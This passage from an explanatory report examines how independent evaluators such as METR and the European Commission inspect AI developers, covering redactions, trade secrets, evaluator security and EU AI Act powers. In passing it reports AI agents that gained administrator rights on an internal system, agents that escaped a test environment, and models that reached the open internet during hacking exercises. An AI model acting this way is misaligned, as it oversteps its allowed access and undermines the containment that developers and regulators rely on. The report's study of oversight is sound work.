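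The check works because the board and the transcripts describe the same events, so anyone hiding an agent would have to alter both. A zero-knowledge proof about committed files can make this comparison only if someone thinks to commit both sets of records and write the test. Once a person has devised the check, an automated auditor in an enclave could repeat it every week. But both sets of records came from OpenAI, and the agents had gained administrator rights on the system behind the board before OpenAI copied it. METR thought it unlikely that anyone had materially altered the board's entries but could not rule it out.

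Keeping the data on OpenAI's premises made it harder to take secrets away but also harder to check the findings. After leaving, the investigators pieced together one quoted message from two fragments when they could no longer consult the original, and they say they are not confident that it is fully accurate.

### What the company could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the rest and marked them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR could state whether the redactions mattered, and it said at the start of its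 report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Pressure can affect a report even when nothing is redacted. METR changed some of its report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. It knew that a damaging report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and says this influenced its judgment calls during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

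METR had been similarly frank about an earlier exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. None of them had a right to approve the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. A fifth company could therefore have joined and withdrawn after a bad result without the report showing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

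### How Anthropic's terms changed

Anthropic's agreements with METR changed considerably within a few months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, so they had few secrets to reveal.

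A second project went much deeper. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let METR interview its staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

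Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. The argument is reasonable, but outsiders still have to rely on METR's word about evidence they cannot see.

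Some evidence suggests that the redactions did not decide the verdict. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based on the same access, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a company with full control over the text might have preferred to leave out.

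In October Anthropic went further and admitted six METR employees on a continuing basis, with desks and company computers. Their access is broad, but NDTV reports that it excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information fixed in advance, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing the redacted text.

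| METR's work in 2026 | What it could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, February–March | Internal models with their private reasoning; non-public information on their use | Redaction and silent withdrawal, but no approval of the final text |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine researchers | Redaction of any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
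| Review of Anthropic's misalignment report, October | The company's internal report | Veto and redaction |
| Study of Anthropic's research speed, August–November | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Redaction, which METR could disclose |
| Six resident evaluators at Anthropic, from October | Most internal systems | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |

Developers and evaluators still negotiate these terms case by case. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what resident evaluators should see or how they should report. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI testing the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Their visit was long compared with the Hugging Face investigation, but it was still temporary.

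Funding affects independence too, though even an evaluator that takes no money needs the company to invite it back. METR relies on donations and raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so $400,000 of credits is useful to it but not essential. Accenture, a consultancy that also evaluates Anthropic's models, has a closer financial tie, since it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that critics see the same conflicts of interest as in accounting and want governments to regulate instead.

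### Secrets that leave with the evaluator

Developers object mainly that a visitor learns things a competitor would pay for. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work with other companies, although Clubic adds that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An evaluator can also reveal valuable information unintentionally. For example, one who knows that a laboratory tried and abandoned a training method may look skeptical when another laboratory proposes it.

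METR trains its staff for situations like this. They rehearse answers to awkward questions and refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. The training warns about meeting titles that appear on screens outside conference rooms and against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a person who denies false rumors but declines to comment on a true one reveals that it is true. Staff should also be careful with public forecasts on subjects where they may have inside knowledge.

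At Anthropic the six evaluators are also separated from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This limits how many people know the secrets, but one of the six could later take that knowledge to a job at a rival. California, where METR and both developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar people from working for a competitor. The former evaluator would still have a duty of confidentiality, but Anthropic would find it very hard to prove that a good idea of theirs had come from its documents.

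Developers also worry about theft, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 give them some reason to. The theft of a key in March cost about $600,000 in credits. It went unnoticed for three weeks, partly because METR's evaluations normally use so much computing. METR also found that a database it had left exposed in May mistakenly contained some output from sensitive models. An outside researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never got to the database.

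One partial safeguard is for evaluators to work on the developer's computers in the developer's offices, so that they need to copy little to their own servers. Neither of METR's incidents would have exposed documents that never left Anthropic. The evaluators lose some privacy, however, because a company that supplies the computers can probably see which files they open.

The objection about trade secrets is harder to answer. It justifies withholding details that have little to do with safety, but Anthropic's training improvements are commercially valuable for the same reason that they matter to a study of how fast its models are advancing. Letting the evaluator see such information and redacting it afterwards at least produces an informed verdict. If the company withholds it from the start, the evaluator may not know that anything is missing.

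### What the Commission can demand

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission powers over general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any further information it needs to judge whether they comply with the Act. The documentation includes a model's architecture and number of parameters, so the Commission can demand these details from Anthropic, which withholds them from METR.

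If documents are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to evaluate the model itself. The Office can also do so to investigate systemic risks (those large enough to affect the whole EU market), in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and they must have the relevant expertise and no ties to any AI provider.

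Each request from the Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fine. The bank never gets such a statement from the provider that scans its traffic. But although the stated purpose limits what the Commission can ask for, an expert reading the source code can still notice things unrelated to that purpose.

Article 92 of the Act leaves some practical arrangements to implementing rules, in which the Commission must set out how evaluations work and how it selects and involves experts. Separate implementing rules from March 2025 set up the scientific panel of up to 60 members, from which the Commission may draw experts. These details matter to developers because the Act permits a wide range of technical means, and a short visit by two experts to a reading room exposes much less than a copy of the source code on a government server.

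Article 78 requires everyone involved in applying the Act, including outside experts, to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must secure it, and must delete it once they no longer need it. This confidentiality duty has an exception, taken from EU trade-secrets law, for purposes such as revealing wrongdoing in the public interest.

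The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently refusing access, ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer. The percentage is the higher figure for turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model.

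In December 2026 the Commission was close to using these powers. It planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, according to a Bloomberg report of December 4 that Reuters relayed. In October, The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) had said that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models. The OpenAI case concerns agents that escaped a test environment, and Anthropic has disclosed similar events. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that Claude models reached the internet four times during hacking exercises and that METR will investigate those incidents as well.

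The Commission may first have to establish that the Act applies, because some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers such tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and the OpenAI research model that supplied most of the attackers could be one of these. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The Commission could also cite the Act's preamble, under which providers should take measures against systemic risk throughout a model's life. If the exemption did apply, METR would have had access, by invitation, to events that the regulator could not examine.

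### An invitation and a legal demand

| | METR at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | METR and OpenAI by agreement, with dates chosen by OpenAI | The Commission, within the limits of the Act |
| Who can widen it? | OpenAI, by offering more data or another visit | The Commission, by making a further justified request |
| Who decides what to publish? | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | The Commission, subject to its duty of confidentiality |
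| What can the developer do about a leak? | Sue, and refuse future access | Seek damages from the EU |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Only at the risk of a fine or restrictions |

A developer has the most control over a negotiated inspection before it starts. OpenAI could have declined METR's request, and until August no European regulator could have fined it for doing so. Once the inspection began, OpenAI expanded the investigators' access. It invited them back twice, gave them four times as many transcripts, and raised their rate limit on its model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Inspectors have some leverage at that stage, because a company that volunteers for an inspection and then blocks it looks worse than one that never volunteered.

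The Commission does not need the developer's goodwill, but it may learn less from the developer's staff. Articles 91 and 92 do not mention working in a company's offices or talking with its engineers. The nearest equivalent is a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which the AI Office may begin before a formal request. Staff who talk freely with a METR researcher would probably speak to a regulator through lawyers, since an incorrect answer can lead to a fine. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

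Neither arrangement offers a satisfying remedy for a leak. OpenAI could sue METR for breach of contract or under trade-secrets law, and a court could order METR to stop using the information. But a nonprofit with commitments of $71 million could not compensate a developer for losing a method worth billions. The stronger deterrent is that neither OpenAI nor anyone else would invite METR to inspect again.

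The Commission can pay more compensation for a leak than METR can, but it has less to lose from one. EU officials owe a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave office, and the EU must compensate for damage that its institutions unlawfully cause. To win such a case, a developer would have to show a sufficiently serious breach, an actual loss, and a causal link between the two. The link would be very hard to prove if the only evidence were that a rival released a better model a year later. Even after a notorious leak, the developer could not refuse the Commission access, as it could METR, without giving up the European market.

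A bank can request an audit of its AI provider under a data processing agreement, but it must pay for the visit and schedule it at the provider's convenience. The Commission is in a much stronger position, but the developer can still check some of its conduct. The developer can read each request, compare it with the stated purpose, and challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but it cannot check what the Commission's experts discuss among themselves or whether one of them keeps private notes. METR's hosts cannot check these things either once the evaluators leave the building.
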